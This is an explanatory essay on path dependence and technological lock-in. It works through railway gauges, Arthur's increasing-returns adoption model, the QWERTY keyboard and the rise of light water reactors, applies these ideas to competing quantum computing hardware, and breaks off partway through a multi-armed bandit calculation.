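# Path dependence in emerging technologies: how early choices constrain later ones, with quantum technology as the test case

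## Path dependence, lock-in and the choices open in quantum technology

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Economists took up the idea in the 1980s to explain why some technologies outlast the reasons for adopting them, and the width of railway track is one of their clearest examples. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked with horse-drawn coal trams near Newcastle whose rails lay 4 feet 8½ inches apart. He kept that width for his railways without working out what would suit a locomotive. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it, including lines on which trains run at 300 kilometres an hour, though the economic historian Douglas Puffert says engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge.

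The term "path dependence" covers a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that history matters, in that earlier events affect later ones. Few people would deny it, and it explains little because it is true of almost anything. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objected that the phrase had become a fashionable way to say just this and had lost its analytic use. The strong claim adds that each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more attractive, until the outcome is hard to leave. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserves the term for such self-reinforcing processes.

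The American economic historian Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, gave an early definition of a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, some of them matters of chance, can strongly influence the eventual outcome. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, restated this in terms of probability, using a system that moves at random from state to state with fixed odds for each move. If the system can get from any state to any other, its long-run behaviour is normally the same wherever it began. If it has two states that it can enter but never leave, where it ends up depends on which of them it happens to reach. If it has only one such state, it is certain to end there, so the process is not path-dependent. The definition does not require the final state to be a bad one, and whether path dependence also leaves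 people with inferior technology is a separate dispute.

Increasing returns to adoption usually push a technology towards one of the traps, because the more people use it, the more attractive it becomes to the next user. Makers learn to build it better, users gain from a shared network, and suppliers and trained workers gather round it. A switching cost is what a user pays to move to something else, which can include new equipment, retraining and coordination with others. Lock-in is the state in which people go on choosing one option because leaving would cost each of them, acting alone, more than staying, even if another option might have served them better. For example, a railway company that relaid its track alone would cut itself off from its neighbours, though all the companies together might gain from a wider gauge.

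### David's three conditions

David found three conditions for lock-in in the history of the typewriter keyboard, and Puffert applies them to railways.

Technical interrelatedness means that the parts of a system must fit one another, as a train's wheels must fit the track. Railways almost never replace all their track and rolling stock at once, so they replace worn parts with new ones of the same gauge.

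David uses "economies of scale" to mean gains from shared use. Trains can run from one company's line to the next if both use the same gauge, and new railways have nearly always copied the gauge of the lines they connected with, even when their engineers wanted a different width.

Quasi-irreversibility of investment means that people cannot recover what they have spent, whether on equipment or on skills. A typist who has learned one keyboard, for example, cannot sell that training and buy training on another.

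The combination of sunk investment, interrelated parts and gains from common use matters more than any one of them. Durable equipment on its own produces path dependence only until it wears out, and none of the gauge-specific railway equipment of the early nineteenth century is still in service. Sunk investment creates the switching cost. Interrelated parts and gains from common use then rule out switching gradually, so change has to happen all at once and by agreement. We can therefore look for lock-in before it is complete by asking which parts must fit together, who gains from a shared convention, and what spending cannot be recovered.

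### Qubits, gates and errors

Quantum technology makes practical use of the behaviour of single atoms, electrons, particles of light or specially made circuits. It has three branches. Quantum computing processes information held in such systems. Quantum communication sends quantum states from place to place, for example to share encryption keys. Quantum sensing, which has the oldest roots, uses quantum states to measure things. Two quantum effects discovered in 1962 and 1980 became the basis of the international standards for voltage and electrical resistance, according to Kaneko (2026) in *Metrology for Quantum Hardware Standardization*.

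A quantum computer differs from an ordinary one in its unit of information. Both rely on quantum physics, since the silicon transistor depends on it too, as Becker (2026) points out in *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment*. An ordinary bit is 0 or 1, but a qubit can also be in a superposition, a mix of the two written as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition. Describing n qubits in general takes 2ⁿ numbers like α and β, about a thousand trillion for 50 qubits, yet measuring them returns only n ordinary bits. A quantum algorithm therefore has to manipulate the superposition so that wrong answers cancel and right ones become likely, which people know how to do only for certain problems.

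A gate is a basic operation on one or two qubits, often a timed pulse of microwaves or laser light. Its error rate is the chance that it goes wrong. In *Mind the gaps*, Eisert and Preskill (2025) put the two-qubit error rates of the leading machines below 0.5%, and in some cases close to 0.1%. At 0.1%, a run of 1,000 gates has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and a run of 10,000 gates has about one chance in 22,000. Statistical methods can extract an answer from many faulty runs, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the size of the computation. In an October 2026 lecture, *Quantum error correction gets real*, Preskill (2026) said that present machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations and that broadly useful ones will need billions or trillions.

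Error correction is the proposed way to close that gap. It spreads the information of one logical qubit over many physical qubits, so that no single physical qubit holds it. The machine repeatedly runs checks that compare groups of qubits without revealing the stored information, and an ordinary computer uses the results to work out which faults probably occurred. The scheme helps only if physical error rates are below a threshold. Above it, the extra qubits and gates introduce more faults than the scheme corrects.

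Eisert and Preskill give a formula for the surface code, a widely used scheme that needs connections only between neighbours on a flat grid:

P ≈ 0.1 × (p / 0.01)^((d + 1)/2)

Here P is the logical error rate per operation, p is the physical two-qubit error rate, 0.01 is the approximate threshold, and d is the code's distance. A code of distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors and uses d² physical qubits to hold the data. If p is 0.001, raising d by two cuts the logical error rate tenfold, and reaching one error in 100 billion operations takes a distance of about 19. With helper qubits and the overhead of logical gates, that comes to roughly 1,000 physical qubits for each logical one, or a million for a machine with 1,000 logical qubits. If p is 0.005, the formula gives a distance of about 67, which takes twelve times as many data qubits.

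The choice of code and the choice of hardware therefore depend on each other, an example of David's interrelatedness. Other codes need far fewer physical qubits for each logical qubit. Eisert and Preskill describe one that protects 12 logical qubits with 144 physical ones, whereas a surface code of the same length and distance protects one. But the 12-qubit code's checks connect qubits that lie far apart, which is hard to arrange on a chip and easier with atoms that lasers or electric fields can move.

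### Six ways to hold a qubit

Kaneko lists five leading kinds of hardware, and the review *Quantum Computing* (2026) adds topological qubits. Others, such as defects in diamond, have smaller followings.

| Approach | How it stores a qubit | Main strength | Main weakness | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | Two energy levels of a tiny circuit without electrical resistance | Fast gates | Cooling to about 0.02 degrees above absolute zero; links mostly between neighbours | IBM, Google |
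| Trapped ions | Internal states of charged atoms held by electric fields | Very accurate gates; any qubit can interact with any other | Slow gates | Quantinuum, IonQ |
| Neutral atoms | Internal states of uncharged atoms held by laser light | Large arrays with movable connections | Slow movement and measurement of atoms | QuEra, Pasqal |
| Photons | A property of light, such as polarisation | Little disturbance from surroundings | Loss of photons | PsiQuantum, Xanadu |
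| Silicon spins | The spin of an electron in a silicon device | Very small; draws on existing chip manufacture | Few qubits so far; hard to make uniformly | Intel, Diraq |
| Topological qubits | The joint state of particle-like disturbances in a special material | Built-in protection from local noise, in theory | Least developed of the six | Microsoft |

Microsoft has long been the main corporate backer of topological qubits, which is why that row has a single name.

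Superconducting qubits run gates faster than ions do, but ions hold their state longer. By Kaneko's figures, a superconducting qubit typically lasts up to 100 microseconds and a two-qubit gate takes tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, which leaves time for about 1,000 gates of 100 nanoseconds each. An ion can hold its state for 50 seconds, enough for 500,000 gates of 100 microseconds each. But because the ion's gates are a thousand times slower, a computation with 100 million gates in sequence would take 10 seconds on superconducting circuits and nearly three hours on ions, not counting error correction.

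Qubit counts are no better guide. Kaneko reports that IBM has made a chip with 1,121 superconducting qubits and Intel one with 12 silicon qubits. Researchers at Caltech have held more than 6,100 neutral atoms in one array, though holding atoms falls far short of computing with them. Vicinanza (2026), in *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*, describes Quantinuum's Helios as 98 atoms suspended by electric fields in a Colorado laboratory. Helios has yielded 48 error-corrected logical qubits.

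Quanta Magazine's *Building a Quantum Computer, One Fragile Qubit at a Time* (2026) opens by saying that nobody yet knows which kind of qubit will win. Eisert and Preskill make the same point with the example of neutral atoms, which most of the field had paid little attention to only a few years before they wrote, but which by 2025 were leading the way towards early error-corrected computation. Since a latecomer could advance this far, the field is not locked in to one kind of qubit. Kaneko expects several kinds to coexist, each suited to different uses. If he is right, the railway is a poor model for quantum hardware, because machines built from ions and machines built from circuits do not need a common standard in the way that trains on a shared network need a common gauge.

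Some of the investment also carries over from one approach to another. Superconducting and silicon qubits need the same class of refrigerator, while ions, neutral atoms and photons all need lasers. Shared equipment lowers the cost of switching. It could also favour approaches that use equipment suppliers already make in quantity, which would be a less obvious form of increasing returns.

### Standards, funding and types of firm

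An open contest between qubits can still rest on choices that are closing. Three kinds matter most: standards, funding priorities and types of firm.

Standards determine which parts fit together. The two main international standards bodies, the IEC and ISO, run a joint committee on quantum technologies. By February 2026 it had eight working groups, on subjects including terminology, benchmarks, supply chains and communication. Conventions also form without a committee. *Navigating the Socio-Technical Complexity Challenge in Quantum Software Ecosystems* (2026) compares some software platforms to gravity wells, because their pull helps an ecosystem develop but can also close off other designs.

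Funding priorities determine which skills and laboratories exist when an industry begins. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Quantum in the Palm of Your Hand* (2026) traces today's superconducting qubits to basic research that the US Department of Energy supported in 1985. The laboratory belongs to that department, so it has some interest in crediting it. An early grant can also help one approach get started without taking anything from the others.

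Who bears the cost of changing course depends on the type of firm. A full-stack company builds the whole machine, from chip or trap to software, while a supplier sells one layer to many customers. *The Economics of an Open-Source Quantum Computer* (2025) argues that committing to one path is especially expensive for a full-stack developer whose approach fails, and gives Microsoft's setbacks as the example. The order of events also matters. *The landscape of quantum technology companies in 2026* (2026) finds that companies were at work before most of the national policy milestones it examined, so governments were often adding to an industry that had begun to take shape.

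Gercek and Seskir (2024) warn in *Navigating the Quantum Divide(s)* that an early lead in quantum computing could lock infrastructure into one technology even if a better one was possible. *Towards Supporting Quantum Grassroots Organizations in ASEAN* (2026) raises a similar concern about the prominence of superconducting machines and urges continued work on all the approaches. These warnings are about what might happen, and a lead alone is weak evidence of lock-in, because the leading technology may be the best one available.

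The question is whether any standard, funding priority or type of firm has already narrowed what people can build. Good evidence of this would be a design that engineers think would work but builders pass over because of what they have already spent, learned or agreed to. A company that changed course at a price it could afford would be evidence against it.

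## 1983–1989: how a small early lead becomes permanent

Economists knew long before the 1980s that markets behave unusually when a product gets cheaper or better as more people buy it. The English economist Alfred Marshall considered several firms whose costs all fall as they grow, and concluded that one of them would take the whole market. He could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". Economists could work out the possible outcomes but could not predict which one would occur.

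In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist and engineer W. Brian Arthur asked readers to imagine an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no habit of keeping left or right. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone else adopts it, and a dog running into the road at the right moment might decide which side that is. Arthur put such accidents into his model and followed the choices one at a time.

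Arthur recalls in *Increasing Returns* that four leading journals rejected the paper over six years. IIASA, the Austrian research institute that issued the 1983 version, says the paper went through 14 rewrites before the *Economic Journal* published it in 1989. Page writes in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that economists have since cited it more than 13,000 times, and credits Arthur with showing that markets choose the best technology only under certain conditions.

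### Two technologies and two kinds of adopter

In the model a large number of people own an outdated machine, and two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace it. Each owner keeps the old machine until it wears out, then has to choose A or B at once and sticks with it. Half the owners are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. What each gets from a technology depends on how many people have already chosen it:

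| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-type | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of past adopters of A and B. aR, bR, aS and bS are what each type would get from a technology that nobody had used yet, with aR larger than bR and bS larger than aS. Each past adoption adds r to the payoff for type R and s to the payoff for type S. If r and s are positive, the technology shows increasing returns to adoption.

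Arthur then imagines an observer who knows all of this except when each machine will wear out. To this observer, the next person to choose is equally likely to be an R-type or an S-type. Arthur calls the unknown timings "historical small events". They need not be truly random, since an observer with complete knowledge of the world could have predicted them.

Let d be A's lead, the number of A adopters minus the number of B adopters. At the start, each R-type chooses A and raises d by one, and each S-type chooses B and lowers it by one. The lead is therefore a random walk, moving up or down by one with equal odds at each step. How it moves after that depends on the returns.

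With constant returns (r and s both zero), nobody changes preference and the walk goes on for ever. The typical lead grows only as the square root of the number of adoptions, so the leader's market share tends towards 50%. After 100 adoptions a typical lead is about 10, which is a 55% share. After 10,000 it is about 100, a 50.5% share.

With diminishing returns (r and s negative), each adoption makes a technology less attractive. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power in Norway, which becomes more expensive once the best dam sites are in use. If A gets far enough ahead, even R-types choose B, and the lead shrinks. The lead therefore stays between two fixed limits, and the market again ends up split evenly.

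Increasing returns turn those limits into traps. An S-type who would rather have B will still take A if enough other people have done so. To find the point at which that happens, set the S-type's two payoffs equal and solve for the lead. The same step for R-types gives the lead B needs before they desert A:

U = (bS − aS) / s

L = (aR − bR) / r

Once A is more than U ahead, both types choose A, every choice lengthens the lead, and B never gets another adopter. Likewise, once B is more than L ahead, A never gets another adopter. The market can enter either of these states but never leave it, which is David's condition for path dependence.

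The chance that A wins follows from the fact that the coin is fair. A fair walk is as likely to go up as down at each step, so its average position stays at zero until it stops. If A wins with probability P, the walk ends at U with probability P and at −L with probability 1 − P. Setting the average, P × U − (1 − P) × L, equal to zero gives:

P = L / (L + U)

L measures how far B must get ahead before A's supporters abandon A, so A's chance of winning depends on how firmly its supporters prefer it compared with how firmly B's supporters prefer B. On average, the market settles after L × U adoptions.

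### What a head start is worth

Puffert gives a numerical example adapted from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Each adopter gets 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, and every past adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. Both L and U are therefore 2 / 0.1, or 20. At a lead of exactly 20, an S-type gains equally from A and B. If S-types then choose the leader, each technology has a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 400 adoptions on average.

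A lead of 20 after 400 adoptions means 210 to 190, or 52.5% of the market against 47.5%. The contest is already over at that point, but it would still look open to someone who saw only the market shares. The shares drift apart later, as every new adopter makes the same choice.

Suppose instead that A starts with a lead of 10, perhaps because one large customer ordered early. The walk is now 10 steps from a win for A and 30 from a win for B, so A's chance rises from 50% to 75%. Ten orders would shift the odds as much at any later stage, but they are far easier to arrange when hardly anyone has chosen.

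The market settles sooner when returns to adoption are stronger. If each adoption added 0.5 instead of 0.1, the traps would lie only 4 steps from the start, the market would settle after 16 adoptions on average, and a head start of 2 adoptions would give a technology a 75% chance of winning.

Chance has this much influence only when the two camps are nearly equal in size. Arthur notes that the walk drifts if one type is more common. With traps 20 steps away, A wins about 69% of the time if 51% of arrivals prefer it, and about 98% of the time if 55% do. So a technology that most people prefer from the beginning usually wins even under increasing returns.

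### Four properties

Arthur compared the three cases by asking which of four desirable properties a market is certain to have in each. He defined the properties strictly. A market is efficient if adopters never pass over choices that would have given either type a higher payoff. It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in one technology's payoff can alter later choices. It is predictable if the observer can make forecasts of market shares that come ever closer to the true ones. It is ergodic if different sequences of small events almost always lead to the same shares.

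| Returns to adoption | Efficient | Flexible | Predictable | Same result whatever the small events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Diminishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Increasing | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | No | No |

Under increasing returns, an observer who knows everyone's preferences can be sure that one technology will take the whole market, and can use the formula above to calculate each technology's odds. Better information about costs and tastes would not help the observer predict the winner, because the outcome depends on the order in which adopters arrive.

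The market becomes less flexible over time. In the numerical example, when A is 100 adopters ahead, an S-type gets 8 more from A than from B and an R-type gets 12 more. A small tax on A or subsidy to B would not change either type's choice, and the tax or subsidy needed to do so rises with each new adopter.

Showing inefficiency requires a different example, because with the figures above neither technology is better for everyone. If A wins, R-types are pleased, but S-types would have preferred B.

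### When everyone picks the worse technology

In a second table, which Puffert also reproduces, Arthur drops the two types and lets the technologies improve at different rates. After n adoptions, A gives the next adopter a payoff of 10 + 0.1n, while B gives 4 + 0.3n. B starts worse but improves three times as fast, and the two would be level at 13 after 30 adoptions each.

Nobody adopts B. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and takes A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and does the same, and the gap widens with each adoption. If 100 people each make the best choice available at the time, they all choose A and receive 1,495 units in total. They would have received 1,885, or 26% more, if they had all chosen B.

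Chance has no role in this example, since everyone chooses A whatever order they arrive in, which is why David describes the table as a teaching device. The outcome here is bad, while the accidental outcome in the first example is not clearly so. A market can have an outcome that is both accidental and bad when rival technologies improve at different rates and early adopters differ in their tastes.

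Correcting the mistake costs more the later a government tries. At the outset, it could establish B by paying each buyer the difference between 10 and what B offers. That is 6 units for the first person, 5.7 for the second, and nothing after the twentieth, when B offers 10 without a subsidy. The total is 63 units. After 50 people have chosen A, the next person would get 15 from it, and the subsidies needed to draw people to B total about 207. After 100, they total about 435.

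The benefit per remaining adopter also shrinks. At the start, B gives a higher total benefit than A if at least 62 people adopt. Once 50 people have adopted A, switching to B gives a higher total only if more than 111 others have yet to adopt.

Arthur thought that steam cars might be a real case. In the 1890s, steam, electric and petrol cars competed. He wrote that one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam designs of the day between 1896 and 1898, and that larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds changed to petrol and built petrol cars in quantity. A NASA engineer estimated in 1970 that a steam system could weigh about as much as an ordinary car engine and cost no more in fuel. Arthur advised caution about such claims, and an estimate for an engine that nobody has built in volume is weak evidence. But his general point does not depend on steam. If a technology improves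 through use, petrol engines could be better now without having been the better bet in 1896.

### What the model leaves out

These results rest on several simplifications, which Arthur listed.

In Arthur's model, an owner whose machine wears out must replace it right away, and so cannot wait for other people's use to improve a promising technology. Arthur left open what would happen if owners could wait.

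Foresight also doesn't help them, because a person's payoff depends only on how many people chose before. In the second example, even someone who knew that a hundred others would follow would do better with A, because the first user of B gets 4 and the benefits go to later users. The market has no way for later users to pay the earlier ones.

Foresight matters more when how much a person benefits depends on what others do afterwards, as with a typewriter keyboard or a recording format. Arthur expected that people's guesses about the winner could then come true because people acted on them, even if the guesses had little basis. In the 1989 article he argued that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse.

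Arthur's model assumes that nobody owns or promotes either technology, so no firm can sell B at a loss to early users and recover the money from later ones. He excluded patented methods for the same reason. The assumption suits a track gauge or a keyboard layout better than a commercial product, and critics made it their main target.

Finally, the model assumes that payoffs keep rising forever at a steady rate. If each technology in the first example stopped improving after 15 adoptions, adoption could add at most 1.5 to its payoff. That is too little to overcome a preference worth 2, so A and B would share the market indefinitely. Arthur recognised that technologies can coexist if learning runs out. They can also coexist because they suit different users. Ring and mule cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s because the ring was more efficient but worked with only a narrow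 range of cotton grades.

Some of these assumptions do not hold for quantum computing. Firms such as IBM and Quantinuum own and promote their designs, and most potential buyers can wait because their ordinary computers still work. The field therefore has more room to avoid an early mistake than Arthur's adopters do. Whether several kinds of qubit survive will depend partly on whether the gains from learning run out and whether different qubits suit different uses.

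### Typists, employers and the QWERTY keyboard

David explained a real market, the one for typewriters. Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied in 1867 for a patent on a writing machine whose type bars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. The letters printed underneath the paper carriage, so the typist could not see that a jam was repeating the same letter. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture, and its mechanics finished the layout. One of their changes put the R in the top row, so that a salesman could impress customers by typing TYPE WRITER using only that row.

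This gave QWERTY only a tiny lead. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and Remington's typewriter business had recently come close to bankruptcy. Inventors had by then designed typewriters without the type bars that jammed. Some of these had the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, was enough to write over 70% of English words. So the mechanical reason for QWERTY was disappearing just as typewriters were becoming common office equipment.

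According to David, touch typing secured QWERTY's lead. It arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout from the beginning. Learners had good reason to memorise the keyboard that most offices had, while offices buying typewriters cared mainly about which keyboard the available typists knew. Typing schools taught the layout employers asked for because their pupils wanted it. Each QWERTY machine in an office therefore made QWERTY training slightly more valuable, and as more people trained on QWERTY, the next QWERTY machine became a slightly better purchase.

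Employers could have broken the cycle by training their own staff on a different keyboard. David argued that they had little reason to, because a trained typist could leave and take the skill to another firm.

David drew on Arthur's 1983 paper to turn this into a model. Typists with different tastes arrive in random order, and each looks at the machines already in use. He compared the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour, which makes that colour more likely next time. The odds in the urn shift a little with every draw, whereas in Arthur's two-type model they stay even until one technology's lead is large enough that both types choose it. If the advantage of being ahead is strong enough, the urn also ends up almost entirely one colour, and the earliest draws have the most influence on which.

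Makers of typewriters without type bars could fit any keyboard cheaply, but typists would have had to retrain to use a different layout. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of these machines therefore began offering QWERTY as an option. David dates the lock-in to the mid-1890s. QWERTY persisted because thousands of typists had learned it, although none of them had chosen it for the whole industry.

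David also wrote that competition had standardised the industry too early on "the wrong system". He based that judgement on speed tests of a rival keyboard, which later economists disputed. His explanation of how the layout spread does not depend on those tests, because typists and employers would have kept a good layout in use in the same way.

### When governments should act

Arthur thought it was usually best to let the market find the right choice or mixture of technologies when returns diminish. When returns increase, the best technology may not survive, and the timing of any intervention becomes critical.

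In the first numerical example, suppose a government pays 1 unit to everyone who chooses B, starting before anyone has made a choice. R-types now prefer A by 1 instead of 2, and S-types prefer B by 3. The traps move to L = 10 and U = 30, and B's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%. If the same payment starts when A is already 40 ahead, it changes no one's choice.

Arthur therefore recommended that a government that clearly favours one technology steer adoption towards it at the outset. He was wary of trying to keep two rivals in balance later. If road transport has pulled ahead of rail, a small subsidy to rail achieves nothing, and a large enough one may displace road transport.

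Where there is no clear favourite, he considered two ways to get people to try neglected options. One is to give early users a limited right to compensation from later ones, like a patent. If the right covers only a narrow design, latecomers can easily get round it, but if it covers a whole technology, such as steam power, it stops others from exploring. The other is for the government to pay for adoption and exploration along promising but less popular paths.

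This second remedy would work in the example where everyone picks the worse technology, at a cost of 63 units, but it depends on knowing that B improves three times as fast as A, which officials would have to guess. If B improved no faster than A, paying the first 20 people to adopt it would cost 101 units, and B would still offer only 6 against A's 10. Arthur cited the argument over solar energy subsidies as a case where nobody could be sure of the eventual returns, and he accepted that exploring many unknown paths has obvious costs.

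David took up this problem of ignorance in 1987, arguing, according to Puffert, that lock-in may happen before anyone knows the benefits of the different paths. Governments then have only a short time in which a modest push could change the result, and that is when officials know least about the options. By the time they know enough to choose well, a modest push no longer works. The adopters in Arthur's model avoid part of this problem because they know the current benefits of each technology when they choose. The economist Robin Cowan later modelled adopters who have to find out by trial which technology is better.

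David's answer, which he traced back to 1987 and restated in 2000, was that public policy should keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and improve the information on which everyone chooses. He rejected the idea that people who believe in path dependence must want governments to pick winners. He also thought that economists should spend less effort on where the state should intervene and more on when.

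Arthur's second remedy partly serves the same purpose, because paying for use of the less popular technology can also keep the market from settling for longer. The two men differed more over what to do with an early opportunity. Arthur thought a government that was sure of its favourite should use the opportunity to push it, while David put more weight on how often such confidence is premature.

David acknowledged that during a delay people lose the benefits of a technology they could already be using. He proposed weighing that loss against the value of what there is still to learn. The case for waiting is strong while new evidence is arriving quickly and weakens as the evidence slows down.

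## Nuclear reactors: how a navy's choice set the design for civilian power

Governments paid for nuclear power research and often chose what to build, whereas typists and employers settled on QWERTY with nobody in charge. A government that pays for one design to meet its own needs can give that design a lead in a market that does not exist yet. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argued that this is how the light water reactor came to dominate nuclear electricity. The US Navy adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily, and by the time other designs were ready for power stations, light water was too far ahead for them to catch up.

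### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms, which release heat and neutrons that split more atoms. Most designs need a moderator, which slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and all need a coolant to carry the heat away.

Light water reactors use ordinary water both to cool the core and to slow the neutrons. Ordinary water absorbs some of the neutrons, so these reactors need enriched fuel, which has a higher share of easily split uranium than is found in nature.

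Heavy water reactors use water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs far fewer neutrons, so they can run on natural uranium. But heavy water is expensive to make.

Gas graphite reactors slow neutrons with graphite and carry heat away in a gas such as carbon dioxide. The early British and French ones also ran on natural uranium and, like heavy water reactors, were well suited to making plutonium for weapons.

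In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed more likely to dominate than light-water reactors, according to John Lindberg in Nuclear Engineering International.

### From submarines to Shippingport

Diesel engines need air, so a submarine could stay under only as long as its batteries lasted. After World War II the US Navy worked on three solutions: a snorkel, an engine that reused its exhaust with stored oxygen, and a nuclear reactor, which needs no oxygen. In 1946 it sent Captain Hyman Rickover and a few other officers to Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, to study reactors.

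Water suited a submarine because it allowed a compact reactor, naval engineers were used to handling it, and it shielded the crew from radiation. Rickover chose it before some studies of reactor types were complete. General Electric developed an alternative cooled by liquid sodium, a metal that reacts strongly with water. The navy put one in its second nuclear submarine, the Seawolf, and replaced it with a water-cooled reactor after a few years.

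The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, which made speed more important and so favoured the reactor design closest to working. Congress authorised the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, in July 1951, and the navy launched it in January 1954.

By then Rickover was working on a larger reactor for an aircraft carrier. When the government prepared to shelve that project in 1953, he proposed a civilian power station as a fallback, because his engineers could still apply what they learned to a later carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear work, wanted more research before anyone built a plant, but it lost the argument. In December 1953 President Eisenhower promised the United Nations that the United States would help spread peaceful uses of the atom. According to *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* (Rofer,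 2015), adapting the carrier reactor was the fastest way to act on that promise. Work on the plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began within months, and the plant was producing electricity by the end of 1957.

The navy wanted a small, dependable engine quickly and could accept a high price, while an electricity company has plenty of room for a power station and cares most about the cost of electricity. But the navy paid for the early mistakes and for training the companies that would later sell power stations. By the end of 1960 the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and had 33 more under construction. Westinghouse and General Electric, the navy's main reactor builders, had finished or started eight power reactors in the United States and Europe. A third supplier, Combustion Engineering, had also begun working on light-water reactors through a navy contract.

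In Arthur's model, a large early order makes the chosen design more likely to dominate, and the navy ordered reactors before a civilian market existed. Military money can also keep competing options in contention, as DARPA, the US defence research agency, does by testing rival quantum designs.

### Subsidies, fixed prices and a rush of orders

Light water's lead spread to Europe through an American subsidy. In 1958 the United States agreed on a joint reactor programme with Euratom, the atomic energy organisation that six European countries had just founded. The United States supported only reactor types that had been tried on its own soil. France was the only one of the six with its own reactor technology, gas graphite, and had hoped that Euratom would help spread it. Instead, the agreement gave France's neighbours a reason to buy the American design.

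In the United States, Westinghouse and General Electric offered "turnkey" contracts, which fixed the price before construction and made the builder pay any unforeseen costs. General Electric's Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, announced in 1963, was projected to produce electricity at 0.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the cost the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted the year before. Between 1962 and 1965, American utilities ordered 13 nuclear stations.

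The two firms lost money on these contracts but gained a market. John McKitterick, General Electric's vice president for corporate planning, later explained that every delay in winning orders made a rival technology more likely to overtake theirs. Selling at a loss to early buyers, which Arthur's model leaves out, could in principle rescue a promising latecomer, but here the firms used it to sell the design that was already ahead.

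The American orders persuaded European buyers that light water worked, and Cowan points out that the European purchases then reassured the Americans. Much of this confidence went beyond what operating experience supported. In 1968 the largest light water reactor that had run for at least a year had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926. Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, whose book on light water is one of Cowan's sources, put most weight on these expectations. Manufacturers kept announcing that the next, bigger generation would be far cheaper, and it usually was not.

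France gave up its gas graphite design in 1969. Its atomic energy commission had backed the design, but its state electricity company preferred light water. Britain held out longer. In 1965 it chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor, which was developed from its earlier gas graphite plants, but construction was long delayed. In 1974 it switched to its own heavy water design, which its atomic energy authority had judged in 1962 to have more potential than light water. It dropped that design within a few years, and by the end of the decade the government had decided on American-style pressurised water reactors.

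In the United States, six electricity companies planned gas-cooled stations in the early 1970s and then cancelled them. Three of the six were also planning light water stations. They cancelled none of those, and by 1974 construction had begun on all of them.

### Learning by using

Cowan's first explanation for why the lead lasted is learning by using, the economist Nathan Rosenberg's term for what people discover about a complex machine only by running it. The effect can be large. At the Pickering station near Toronto, four heavy water units started up one after another and took 91, 53, 18 and 12 days to reach full power.

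Pickering also shows that designs other than light water could improve with use. Any design probably would have, but light water got far more use than the others. While Canada was developing its own heavy water reactors in the 1960s, the ones other countries finished were small. Sweden's had a capacity of 10 megawatts and closed after ten years, France's had 70 megawatts and Britain's 92.

Learning can lock in a design only if its lessons reach the next buyer. Pickering is weak evidence of that, because the same operator ran four similar units on one site. Martin Zimmerman provided better evidence in 1982, when he estimated that completing the first plant cut the construction cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by a further 4%.

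By those figures, the lead looks surprisingly small. Two completed plants reduce the cost of the third by about 15%, and the gains are already shrinking. A rival that was inherently 20% cheaper to build could have won with its first plant, and one that was 10% cheaper would have needed only a plant or two to catch up. Someone would still have had to pay extra for those plants, as the navy had done for light water. But if learning in construction was this limited, the confidence of buyers and the experience of operators and suppliers must account for much of the lock-in.

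### Slot machines with unknown odds

Learning by using explains why a design improves. Cowan's other mechanism concerns buyers who do not know at first how good each design is. He treats their problem as a "multi-armed bandit", a puzzle from probability theory in which a gambler plays several slot machines one at a time, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and tries to win as much as possible overall. Each play may win money and also reveals something about that machine, but nothing about the others.

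Suppose, using invented numbers, that Design A is known to succeed 50% of the time. Design B is equally likely to be good, succeeding 70% of the time, or bad, succeeding 30% of the time. A planner chooses one design each year and values a success next year at 90% of a success this year.

The odds that B is good start at 1 to 1. Each failure multiplies them by 3/7, because a good design fails 30% of the time and a bad one 70%, and each success multiplies them by 7/3. A planner who cared only about the current year would drop B as soon as the odds fell below 1, but one who looks ahead should be more patient, because every later year benefits if B turns out to be good. With these numbers, B is worth trying until the odds fall below about 0.30. One failure lowers them to 0.43 and a second to 0.18, so the best policy is to use B until its failures outnumber its successes by two, and to use A from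 then on.

This policy sometimes discards a good design. Let x be the chance that a good B ever falls one failure behind. That happens straight away with probability 0.3. Otherwise B moves one success ahead, and must then lose ground twice:

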